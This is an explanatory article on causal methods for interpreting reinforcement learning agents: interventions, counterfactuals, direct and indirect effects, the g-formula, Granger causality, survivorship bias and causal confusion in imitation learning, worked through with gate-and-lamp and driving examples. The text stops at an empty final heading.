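# Which observations cause an agent's choices and returns: causal interpretation of sequential decision-making

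## What does it mean for something an agent observes to affect its return?

In sequential decision-making, an agent acts step by step, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Examples are a program that plays a video game and a controller that waters a crop. At every step the agent receives some information about its surroundings and picks an action. From time to time it also receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains such agents by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can.

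Many of an agent's observations correlate with its later rewards, but only some change what the agent does, and only some change how much reward it receives. Causal interpretation of sequential decision-making tries to distinguish these cases, mostly by changing one thing and measuring the effect on the agent's later choices and total reward. Measuring whether an observation "affects the return" first requires defining the phrase, and several reasonable definitions give different answers for the same agent.

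### The loop between agent and environment

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes the standard model of how an agent interacts with its environment. At step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state, where it selects another action. The sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. When the interaction divides into separate runs, such as plays of a game, each run is called an episode.

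One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go home to recharge. Each can earns 1, and running the battery flat costs 3, because somebody has to rescue the robot. Searching finds more cans than waiting does, but it drains the battery, so the action that pays best now can leave the robot in a worse position later. For this reason the agent aims at the return, the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

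Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, which is how *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) scores a single finished episode.

A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities of actions. A return belongs to one episode, and a value is the average return over all the episodes that might follow. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the two usual versions of value: V(s), the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Many trained agents contain a network that estimates one of these. The estimate can change without the return changing,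 so something that influences the estimate may not influence the return.

The state also differs from the observation. The state is how the world is, and the observation is what the agent receives of it. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. In this version, every tile has a 90% chance at each step of appearing empty, whatever is on it, so an agent has to combine observations from tens of steps to know where the boxes are. Agents that play from images commonly keep the last few frames or carry a memory from step to step, as *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes. With a memory, an agent can act at step 40 on something it saw at step 10.

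The boundary between agent and environment is partly a convention. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors, its sensors and the computation of its rewards. A smudge on the robot's camera is therefore part of the environment, even though the camera is attached to the robot.

### A causal model of an episode

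The most common way to make "affects" precise is to use a structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) adopts the definition given by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has endogenous variables, which it explains, and exogenous variables, which represent chance and everything outside the model. Each endogenous variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes, called its parents, and the exogenous variables assigned to it. The last part of the model is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

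In a small example task, a gate is open half the time. A lamp is supposed to be lit when the gate is open and dark when it is closed, and it is correct 90% of the time. The agent sees only the lamp. If the lamp is lit, the agent tries to go through the gate, which earns +1 if the gate is open and −1 if it is closed. If the lamp is dark, the agent takes a detour and earns 0. The lamp's parent is the gate, the action's parent is the lamp, and the return's parents are the action and the gate.

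The literature contains examples that closely resemble the lamp. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right answer depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The step count is a proxy feature, which the system uses because it correlates with physical activity.

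An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the value x and leaves the other functions unchanged. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes this as severing X from its parents. The intervention can therefore affect only X and the variables downstream of it. For example, wiring the lamp to stay lit changes the agent's behaviour but doesn't move the gate.

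Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three activities that require different information. Seeing means observing events and recording which ones occur together. Doing means intervening. Imagining means asking what would have happened if a past event had gone differently, such as whether the hard braking prevented the accident. Their clinic example shows that the treatment with the higher recovery rate in the records can be the worse one to give everyone. Patients' ages are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to everyone else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is positive. If Δ = 0.1, the records show that 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do. But 40% would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and only 30% if everyone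 received treatment 1. The ranking reverses because age is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery.

Answering a counterfactual question requires more of a model than predicting the effect of an intervention. Buesing and colleagues first infer the exogenous variables from what happened, then make the intervention and run the functions forward with those inferred values. Suppose that in one episode the gate was closed, the lamp was lit by mistake, and the agent went through and lost 1. Had the lamp been dark, the agent would have taken the detour and earned 0.

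The 90% figure does not determine what the agent would have earned if the gate had been open. If the lamp's fault is that it shows the opposite of the truth in one episode out of ten, the same fault would have left it dark at an open gate, and the agent would have earned 0. If instead the lamp is stuck on in a tenth of episodes, stuck off in another tenth, and works in the rest, it must have been stuck on in this episode, so the agent would have gone through the open gate and earned +1. Both lamps are right 90% of the time whether the gate is open or closed, so no amount of watching the agent would distinguish them. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes the general point that the transition probabilities that suffice for prediction and planning do not suffice for counterfactuals. Researchers therefore add assumptions. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement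 Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) assume that each variable equals some function of its parents plus a noise term, which lets them recover the noise by subtraction.

Longer episodes need the same kind of graph with a copy of each variable for every step:

```
S1 ----------> S2 ----------> S3      state of the world
 |          ^   |          ^   |
 v         /    v         /    v
O1        /    O2        /    O3      what the agent receives
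 |       /      |       /      |
 v      /       v       /      v
A1 ----+       A2 ----+       A3      what the agent does
```

Each reward depends on the state and action around it, and the return is the sum of the rewards. If the agent has a memory, there are also arrows from O1 to A2 and A3 and from O2 to A3. Buesing and colleagues treat the policy as the function that produces the actions, and running a different policy as an intervention that replaces this function at every step. Bareinboim and colleagues do the same. In their toy inventory problem, replacing the manager's stocking rule with another raises the long-run discounted profit from 1 to 8.2, although demand, prices and everything else in the model behave as before.

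The graph also shows why prediction and causation are easy to confuse in sequential decision-making. The first observation influences the first action, which influences the second state, which influences the second observation. The second observation is therefore partly a result of the agent's own earlier action.

### Four places to intervene

To study what affects an agent's choices and returns, a researcher can intervene in this graph at the state, the observation, the action, or inside the network that computes the action.

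Changing the world's state means, for example, opening the gate by hand, or editing a game's memory so that an enemy is actually in a different place. The change affects everything downstream, so the lamp responds to the gate, the agent responds to the lamp, and the reward depends on both the gate and the agent's action.

Changing the observation alone means lighting the lamp without touching the gate, or erasing the enemy from the image while leaving it in the game. The agent then acts on a false observation, but its rewards still depend on the true state of the environment. We can either set the observation to a chosen value or remove the information it carries. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the second option by deleting the arrow from the observation to the decision, and calls the observation material if the best achievable expected return then falls.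 The arrow is harder to delete in a trained network, because the network needs some input. Shi and colleagues note that the simplest substitute is a gray square over part of the image, and that a good substitute removes information without adding any. A gray square may well fail that test if the network was never trained on images containing one.

Altering an observation can also produce a state that could not occur. Wang and colleagues object to methods that change one feature of a state and ignore how its features depend on each other, because this makes impossible states more likely. For example, if humidity affects a crop's weight, changing the humidity but not the weight may describe a field that could not exist.

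Changing the action means sending the agent through the gate whatever the lamp shows, or choosing its action by coin flip. The value Q(s, a) already describes such a change, because it is the expected return when the first action is set to a and the policy chooses the later ones. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write it with do(A = a) to distinguish it from the average return over recorded steps where the agent happened to take action a. The two differ when a hidden variable influences both the choice and the reward.

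An experimenter can also intervene inside the agent. A neural network turns an observation into an action through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which sit between O and A in the graph. Suppose one unit in the gate agent's network is active whenever the lamp is lit. The experimenter can switch that unit on while the lamp is dark. If the agent then heads for the gate, the unit is on the causal path from lamp to action. If the agent's action doesn't change, the unit only carried a copy of the information, and the lamp affected the agent's choice through some other part of the network.

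All four also require choosing when to stop measuring. A test can end with the agent's next action. In a closed-loop test, the episode continues with the altered agent or observation, so early changes affect what the agent receives later. Only a closed-loop test measures a return.

### Effects within a step, across steps, and along separate paths

A feature is one component of an observation, such as an object, a region of an image or a sensor reading. A spatial effect is the effect of one feature within an observation, and a temporal effect is the effect of an observation or action at one step on choices or rewards at later steps.

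Wang and colleagues study an irrigation controller that sets the daily amount of water from humidity, crop weight and radiation. Some causal arrows run between features of the same state, as from humidity to crop weight. Others run from the state to the action and belong to the policy, and the rest run from one day to the next and belong to the environment. The importance of a feature for today's action is the size of the change in the action when the feature moves by a small amount δ, divided by δ, with that day's chance events held fixed. The same calculation for an earlier day's feature gives a temporal effect, such as that of today's humidity on tomorrow's irrigation. Wang and colleagues argue that saliency maps, images that score how strongly each part of an observation influences a network's output, cannot capture temporal effects because they model only a single time step.

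Even within one day, humidity affects the irrigation decision in two ways, since the controller reads humidity directly and also reads the crop weight that humidity influences. The direct effect is the effect with the variables in between held fixed, while the total effect includes their response. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates the difference with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect could be small or even favourable while its direct effect is harmful.

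A direct effect can depend on the value at which the other variables are held fixed. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If the aspirin is fixed at some dose in both conditions, the treatment helps, and Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect. If it is fixed at the amount the patient takes when untreated, which is none, the treatment does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. The choice of value makes no difference in a linear system, but a policy that switches abruptly between actions is far from linear.

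Direct effects are harder to define in long episodes, because every variable between an early observation and a late reward could be held fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) gives an example with two variables, Z and V, between cause and outcome, where the effect that bypasses Z still passes through V. Unlike the total effect, the direct effect of the observation at step 3, for example, is defined only once we specify which variables stay fixed.

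### The lamp and the gate in numbers

The gate is open half the time and the lamp is right 90% of the time, so there are four cases:

| Gate | Lamp | Probability | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | lit | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | through | +1 |
| open | dark | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | detour | 0 |
| closed | lit | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | through | −1 |
| closed | dark | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | detour | 0 |

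The agent's average return is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. No policy based only on the lamp does better, because going through when the lamp is dark would lose 0.8 on average, and taking the detour when it is lit would forgo 0.8.

When we only observe the lamp, it is lit in half of all episodes, and in those the gate is open with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The average return when the lamp is lit is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 0 when it is dark. The lamp predicts a difference of 0.8 in the return.

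Suppose we now set the lamp by hand. Under do(lamp = lit), the agent always goes through, but setting the lamp doesn't affect the gate, which is still open half the time, so the average return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Under do(lamp = dark), the agent always takes the detour and gets a return of 0. The lamp completely determines the action, but switching it from dark to lit does not change the average return.

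The average effect is zero, but the lamp affects the return in every episode. Setting the lamp to lit rather than dark raises the return by 1 when the gate is open and lowers it by 1 when the gate is closed. The gate is open in half the episodes, so these effects cancel on average. If the gate were open 70% of the time, setting the lamp to lit rather than dark would raise the average return by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

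Next, suppose the lamp works normally but a fair coin chooses the action. Half the time the agent takes the detour and earns 0. The other half it tries the gate, which is equally likely to be open or closed, and earns 0 on average. The average return therefore drops from 0.4 to 0. Jamming the lamp in either position also lowers the average return by 0.4 compared with a working lamp. The earlier effect of zero came from comparing one jammed lamp with the other, and neither gives the agent any information about the gate.

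With the coin, recorded data can also mislead. The agent's average return is 0.8 in ordinary episodes where it goes through, but 0 when it is forced through every time. An analyst whose records included the action and the return but not the lamp could easily conclude that going through is worth 0.8.

With do(gate = open), the lamp is lit 90% of the time and the agent earns 1 each time it is lit, for an average return of 0.9. With do(gate = closed), the lamp is lit by mistake 10% of the time and the agent loses 1 each time it is lit, for an average return of −0.1. The total effect of the gate on the return is 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1.0.

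If we hold the lamp lit while setting the gate, the agent goes through both times, earning +1 when the gate is open and −1 when it is closed. The direct effect is 2, twice the total effect. If we hold the lamp dark, the agent takes the detour both times, so the direct effect is 0. These are controlled direct effects in Pearl's sense. For the natural direct effect of opening a closed gate, the lamp behaves as it would have with the gate closed. It is then lit 10% of the time, and opening the gate changes the return from −1 to +1 only in those cases, so the effect is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

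The total effect is smaller than the direct effect with the lamp held lit because the lamp normally protects the agent from most closed gates. Holding it lit removes that protection, so the gate's position has its full effect on the return.

### Which methods answer which question

"Does the lamp matter?" is thus several questions, and each kind of method answers a particular one.

| Question | What to compare | Answer | Kind of method |
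|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lamp predict the return? | Lit and dark episodes, nothing altered | 0.8 | Statistics on recorded episodes |
| Does the lamp determine the action? | The action with the lamp set to lit and to dark | Completely | Altering the observation for one step |
| Does a lit lamp raise the average return? | Whole episodes with the lamp set to lit and to dark | 0 | Altering the observation in a closed-loop test |
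| Does the agent profit from choosing by the lamp? | Normal choices and random ones | 0.4 | Randomising actions, or removing the information |
| Does the gate affect the return? | Whole episodes with the gate set open and closed | 1.0 | Editing the state of a simulator |
| How much of that bypasses the lamp? | The same, with the lamp held fixed | 2 if lit, 0 if dark | Direct-effect analysis |
| Did the lamp decide this episode? | The episode and its counterfactual | +1 or −1 | Counterfactual inference in a causal model |

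The first row includes the classical test for Granger causality, a relation that holds when the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what other information gives. The test needs only recorded series, but if the records omit the gate, it can't distinguish the lamp's effect from that of the gate behind it. Shi and colleagues borrow the idea but run the trained agent on inputs with some features removed and compare its outputs, which puts their method closer to the second row. Perturbation-based saliency maps also belong in that row. A map for this agent would correctly put all its weight on the lamp, but it wouldn't show whether the lamp affects the agent's return. Interventions on activations address the second row's question inside the network by testing which intermediate values carry the lamp's influence. To divide a return among several features, for instance with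 Shapley values (a rule for sharing a total among contributors), a researcher must first choose which comparison in the table to divide.

The fourth row also involves a choice between testing a fixed agent and letting the agent adapt. Randomising a trained agent's actions measures how much return it gains from its way of choosing them. Deleting the lamp and then finding the best policy without it, as Everitt and colleagues do when they test whether an observation is material, measures how much the lamp adds to the return of an agent that can adapt. Both are 0.4 here, but they can differ. Suppose a second lamp always shows the same thing as the first, and the agent still looks only at the first. Jamming the first lamp still lowers this agent's return by 0.4, whereas a new agent trained without that lamp would read the second one and lose no return.

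Everitt and colleagues also define the value of control, which is how much the best achievable return would rise if the agent could choose how a variable behaves. For the gate this is 0.6, since an agent that could keep the gate open would always earn 1. For the lamp it is 0.1, since the agent would make the lamp accurate and earn 1 in the half of episodes with an open gate, for an average of 0.5. Control over the lamp has value even though switching it from dark to lit is worth nothing, because the agent benefits when the lamp matches the gate.

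Much of this framework needs only a causal graph, so a designer can check before training whether an agent could have any reason to respond to a variable or to control it. However, the designer must already know the causal structure, and the graph alone doesn't show how strong one incentive is compared with another. The definitions also concern optimal policies, while a trained network may follow a suboptimal policy and rely on features that an optimal agent would ignore. Finding out which features such a network relies on requires experiments on the network itself.

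## Why can a feature predict the return without causing it?

The lamp in the gate task predicted the return because the gate affected both. Records of an agent's behaviour contain several other sources of misleading correlation, and some make a helpful action look harmful. A driving example shows how they arise. The return is −1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is minus the probability of a crash, and we can compare crash probabilities instead of expected returns.

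### Braking in a driving log

Suppose a log covers many short drives and lists, for each one, whether the driver braked and whether the car crashed. A hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, occurs in 20% of drives. The driver brakes in 90% of drives with a hazard and in 10% of drives without one. A hazard leads to a crash with probability 0.3 if the driver brakes and 0.8 otherwise, and drives without a hazard never end in a crash. In 1,000 drives, the expected counts are:

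| | Driver braked | Driver did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 180 drives, 54 crashes | 20 drives, 16 crashes |
| No hazard | 80 drives, 0 crashes | 720 drives, 0 crashes |
| All drives | 260 drives, 54 crashes (0.21) | 740 drives, 16 crashes (0.02) |

In the log, drives with braking end in a crash about ten times as often as drives without it. Yet if we made the driver brake on every drive, hazards would still occur in 20% of them, and the crash probability would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If we prevented braking on every drive, it would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. So braking lowers the crash probability by 0.10, even though it predicts a crash.

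The hazard is a confounder because it both prompts the driver to brake and causes crashes. About 69% of the drives with braking contain a hazard, compared with 3% of the drives without braking, so the raw comparison is mostly between dangerous drives and safe ones. An observation can have the same correlation with crashes. A dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes would predict crashes exactly as well as braking does, but if the driver ignores the light, switching it on by hand would neither cause nor prevent crashes.

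If the log also records hazards, an analyst can recover the right answer. The analyst computes the crash rate separately for drives with and without a hazard, then weights the two rates by how common hazards are in all drives:

P(crash | do(brake)) = P(hazard) × P(crash | brake, hazard) + P(no hazard) × P(crash | brake, no hazard) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06

Epidemiologists call this standardisation. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, give three conditions for it to work. Consistency means that the outcome recorded after an action is the one that imposing the action would have produced. Conditional exchangeability means that, among drives with the same recorded circumstances, those where the driver braked would have had the same average outcome as the others if the driver had acted the same way in all of them. This fails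 if the driver reacts to something the log omits. Positivity means that every action has some chance of occurring in every recorded situation.

Positivity is a serious obstacle for logs of trained agents, because many of these agents always choose the same action for a given input. Their logs then contain no cases where the agent took a different action on the same input. If the driver had always braked for hazards, the 20 drives in the upper right cell would be missing, and the 0.8 could not be estimated from the log.

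### Confounding that varies over time

Longer episodes add a problem that standardisation cannot solve. Suppose the driver now makes two decisions. At the start, the driver decides whether to slow down, for reasons unrelated to the road, and does so in half of all drives. Slowing early cuts the chance of a later hazard from 0.6 to 0.3. The driver then brakes in 90% of drives with a hazard and 10% of those without, and the crash probabilities are as before. We want to know how much slowing early would reduce crashes if the driver braked later in every drive.

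An analyst who ignores the hazard would compare drives by their two actions alone. Among drives with later braking, 24% of those that began slowly end in a crash, compared with 28% of the rest. The true reduction is larger, as explained below. The estimate for later braking is much worse. Among drives that began slowly, 24% crash with later braking and 4% without it, because the hazard confounds the effect of later braking, as it did in the simpler log.

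Holding the hazard fixed corrects the comparison for later braking but distorts it for early slowing. If a hazard is present and the driver brakes, the crash probability is 0.3 whether or not the driver slowed early. Without a hazard, it is 0. Slowing early therefore makes no difference within either group, and the analyst would conclude that it is useless. The comparison misses its benefit, which comes entirely from preventing hazards. *Time-varying confounding*, a chapter of University of Oxford lecture notes, describes the same dilemma for regression. Leaving out the intermediate variable confounds the later treatment, while including it blocks a path from the earlier one.

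The epidemiologist James Robins solved the problem with what he called the g-formula, which he introduced in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986). For a first action a₁, a second action a₂, a variable L measured between them and an outcome Y, it is:

E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = Σₗ E[Y | a₁, L = l, a₂] × P(L = l | a₁)

The sum runs over the possible values of L. The g-formula weights each value by its frequency after the first action a₁, rather than by its frequency in all drives as ordinary standardisation would. This allows early slowing to affect the hazard. With later braking imposed, the crash probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 after slowing early and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 otherwise.

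| Actions | Ignoring the hazard | Holding the hazard fixed | g-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow early, brake later | 0.24 | 0.135 | 0.09 |
| Keep going, brake later | 0.28 | 0.135 | 0.18 |
| Slow early, no later braking | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Keep going, no later braking | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The third column weights drives by the overall hazard rate of 45%. Its figures show the correct direction for the later action's effect but don't capture the early action's effect at all. Ignoring the hazard makes the most dangerous sequence, in which the driver neither slows nor brakes, look safer than either sequence with later braking.

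Shinozaki and Suzuki built a hypothetical cohort of 15,000 people to test these calculations against a known truth. Their data include each group's risk under all four combinations of an early and a late exposure, which no real study could observe. Receiving both exposures lowers the true risk from 0.66 to 0.48. Ignoring the intermediate variable makes the exposures appear to raise the risk, from 0.39 to 0.51. Adjusting for the variable as if it were a baseline characteristic gives a risk of 0.59 with or without the exposures, so they appear to have no effect. The g-formula reproduces the true risks exactly.

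The formula gives the right answer only under sequential exchangeability, also called no unmeasured confounding at any step. This means that at each decision, given the recorded history, the choice of action must be unrelated to how the episode would turn out under any given course of action. Positivity and consistency must also hold at every step. A human driver may brake because of a pedestrian's expression that no sensor recorded, and then the formula gives a wrong answer that can't be detected from the data. This problem is easier to avoid with an artificial agent. If the log contains everything that entered the agent's policy, including any memory, then nothing unrecorded can influence its actions except random choices.

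Comparing only drives that contain a hazard can mislead even when the records are perfect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that fixing an intermediate confounder can also open new non-causal paths between the early action and the outcome. Suppose half the roads are icy, which the log does not show. When the driver slows early, a hazard follows in 50% of icy drives and 10% of dry ones. When the driver keeps going, a hazard follows in 80% of icy drives and 40% of dry ones. The overall chances of a hazard remain 0.3 and 0.6. But among drives with a hazard, the road is icy in 83% of those that began slowly and 67% of the others. If ice also makes crashes more likely, slowing early will appear harmful within this group. The g-formula still works here because the ice does not influence either of the driver's actions.

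Part of the difficulty comes from asking about a sequence of actions. The early choice was effectively random, so a plain comparison is enough to find the total effect of slowing early when the driver brakes later as usual. With the usual braking, a hazard leads to a crash with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35, and slowing early reduces the probability of a crash from 0.21 to 0.105. But to find out how a new policy would perform, we have to impose actions at several steps.

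With more decisions, the g-formula becomes a series of nested averages, which *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* writes out for three decision points. An analyst first predicts the outcome from the full history, then averages that prediction over the last covariate given the history before it, and repeats the averaging back to the start. The usual implementation needs a model of how each covariate depends on the past, which is harder to specify when there are many covariates of different types. For an agent that receives images, this would mean modeling the images that follow each action.

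### Granger causality

Economists often have long records of several changing quantities and little chance to experiment on them. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a definition of causality that needs only prediction and the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous step, and let σ²(X | U) be the variance of the error in the best prediction of X from U. A series Y causes X if

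σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

that is, if removing the past of Y makes the best prediction of X worse. Granger called the use of U "completely unreal" and replaced it with a chosen set of relevant series, usually with linear predictors. In practice, as *Granger causality* describes, researchers drop some variables from a larger set and test whether models of the remaining ones fit less well.

If each crash in the driving log comes one step after the driver's decision, braking can pass this test even when the model gets the direction of its effect wrong. When the log records only braking and crashes, past braking improves the prediction of crashes, so braking Granger-causes them and appears to increase them. When the analyst adds hazards, past braking still improves the prediction, but it now predicts fewer crashes, which is the right direction. The dashboard light would also pass the test without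 hazards, although it has no effect on crashes.

Granger acknowledged that spurious causality can appear between two series when the analyst leaves out a third that drives both. He also noted that recording data too rarely can make a one-way influence look simultaneous or like feedback in both directions. Under his definition, a series that is exactly predictable from its own past cannot have any other cause, because no further information can improve a perfect prediction. This matters for deterministic simulators, where much of what happens may be predictable in this way.

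Redundant series cause the opposite error. Granger considered two noisy recordings of the same hidden series, which is the real cause of X. Either recording passes the test if the set contains only it and X, but he wrote that neither causes X when the set contains both. This holds only when the recordings are exact copies, since a second recording with independent noise would still improve the prediction a little. For example, if a log contains both the brake pedal's position and the brake light's state, dropping either loses no information, so neither passes the test.

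Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, show when findings about Granger causality support claims about interventions. They draw an arrow from one series to another when the first Granger-causes the second, given all the other series. Under their assumptions, if there is no arrow, intervening on the first series has no effect on the second at the next step. If no chain of arrows leads from the first to the second, the intervention has no effect at any later step either. An arrow means only that the first series is a potential cause of the second.

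Their assumptions are substantial. Someone must be able to carry out the intervention, and it must leave the past and the other simultaneous variables unchanged. It must affect the future only through the history of the series in the system, including any that cannot be observed. The system must also include enough series to make these assumptions plausible, so the graph must show hidden series when there is reason to suspect them. Granger's original definition has a similar requirement about which series to include, but it does not address whether an intervention is possible.

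A model can get direct influences wrong and still give the right total effect. In one example, series 3 influences series 2 one step later, and series 2 influences series 1 one step after that. A hidden series also influences series 2 after one step and series 1 after two. Each visible influence has strength 0.5, each hidden influence has strength 1, and the hidden series has the same variance as the noise. Raising series 3 by 1 therefore raises series 1 by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 two steps later. But the best linear prediction from the visible series gives series 2 a weight of 1.0, twice its true influence, because series 2 also carries information about the hidden series. It gives series 3 a direct weight of −0.25, although series 3 has no direct influence on series 1. Adding the two routes from series 3 to series 1 still gives the correct total effect, 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.25.

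The errors cancel because the hidden series does not affect series 3, so it does not confound the intervention. Eichler and Didelez give a graphical test for this, called the back-door criterion. If a hidden series were related to both series 3 and series 1, the calculation would generally fail. The effect may still be recoverable if all of it passes through a recorded series between the two and some further conditions hold. These results cover one intervention at one time, but a policy determines an agent's action at every step. Their later article, *On Granger causality and the effect of interventions in time series*, extends the analysis to multiple and sequential interventions.

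### Selection by survival

Any analysis of the later steps in a log uses only the episodes that lasted that long, and these can differ from the episodes that ended earlier.

For example, half of all drives begin on a mountain pass and half on a flat road. Half the drivers in each group are careless. On the pass, careless drivers crash with probability 0.8, and nobody else crashes on this first stretch. The survivors then join a motorway, where careless drivers crash with probability 0.3 and careful ones never do. Only one in six drivers who arrive from the pass is careless, compared with half of those from the flat road, so the crash rate on the motorway is 0.05 after the pass and 0.15 after the flat road.

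Among drives that reach the motorway, a mountain pass in the early observations predicts a higher return, although it makes no driver safer. Over whole drives, the crash rate is 0.43 with a pass and 0.15 without one. The simplest remedy is to start counting before the selection happens and include the episodes that ended early. A similar problem affects any feature that appears only late in a game. An agent has to survive a long time to observe the feature, so the feature predicts a high total score even if it has no effect on the score.

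Robins developed his method for a related problem in occupational health, the healthy worker survivor effect. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to the factory's emissions. The workers with the longest exposure are therefore unusually healthy, which can hide the harm the exposure does. Employment status influences later exposure, predicts death and can result from earlier exposure, so adjusting for it does not solve the problem, just as holding the hazard fixed did not. When Robins reanalysed records of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found increases in overall and lung cancer mortality that standard methods had failed to detect.

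### Causal confusion in imitation learning

The correlations described so far can mislead an analyst, and a policy can also learn them. Imitation learning trains an agent from recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed, and the agent then takes the predicted action.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts the driver's next action well because braking usually lasts for more than a moment. A network that learns to imitate the driver from the whole image can therefore learn to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered in the images, the network has to learn from the road instead, and it drives better.

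If the expert brakes for 10 consecutive steps in every 100, and the light shows whether the car was braking one step earlier, then copying the light gives the right action in 98 of those 100 steps. The two errors come when braking starts and when it stops. Yet a car that starts with the light off and follows this rule will never brake.

In the causal graph, the previous state and action are the confounder. They influence the current observation, including the light, and they correlate with the expert's current action. The resulting correlation between the light and the expert's action holds in any recording of the expert, so testing the network on more recordings doesn't reveal the fault. The correlation breaks once the network drives, because its own actions then determine its observations. Machine learning researchers call this change in the data distributional shift.

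De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in standard benchmarks. They used MountainCar (in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and three Atari games, which showed the previous action as a small number on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical. Agents with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed altogether. In Pong, the agent with the extra number predicted the expert's held-out actions better but earned lower rewards.

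Dequan Wang and colleagues tested driving networks in a more realistic setting, the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99). But it drove about half the distance and needed 2.9 interventions on average, against 1.3. It also had about twice as many collisions, though these varied widely. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, since a history of positions contains much more than the previous action. The benchmark tests are stronger evidence because they added only one known feature.

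De Haan and colleagues' proposed remedy treats each feature as either a cause of the expert's action or a nuisance, which gives 2ⁿ combinations for n features. They trained one network to work with any combination by hiding random subsets of the features during training and giving it a list of the visible ones. They then looked for the right subset by intervention. In one version, the agent ran whole episodes with different subsets, and they used regression on the returns to estimate which features helped. In the other, an expert chose actions for the states where the candidate policies' actions differed most.

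Running episodes worked better. In MountainCar and the hopping task, it identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. In the hopping task, a method that imitates whole trajectories needed about 1,500 episodes. The expert's answers did not help in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

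The method also needs features that separate causes from nuisances. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation, so that each new input combined all three, lowered the score after the search from −137 to −145 when the search used episodes and from −140 to −165 when it used expert answers. For the games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and this compression itself lowered performance somewhat.

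Later work relaxed some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the case where the nuisance is the agent's previous action, as with the brake light. Because the nuisance is known in advance, the learner can train from recordings alone, without running episodes or consulting an expert. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead choose the state in which an episode starts. This lets them decide which features occur together, so earlier actions cannot have linked those features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert. The method still needs separated features, and they demonstrated it on two small control tasks, a balancing pole and a reaching arm.

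An agent can also fail because it observes too little, for example when the expert reacts to something missing from the recording. Bareinboim and colleagues (2026) address this with a complete graphical condition for when behavioural cloning can match the expert's performance. Applying it requires a causal diagram of the task.

### What a simulator removes and what it leaves

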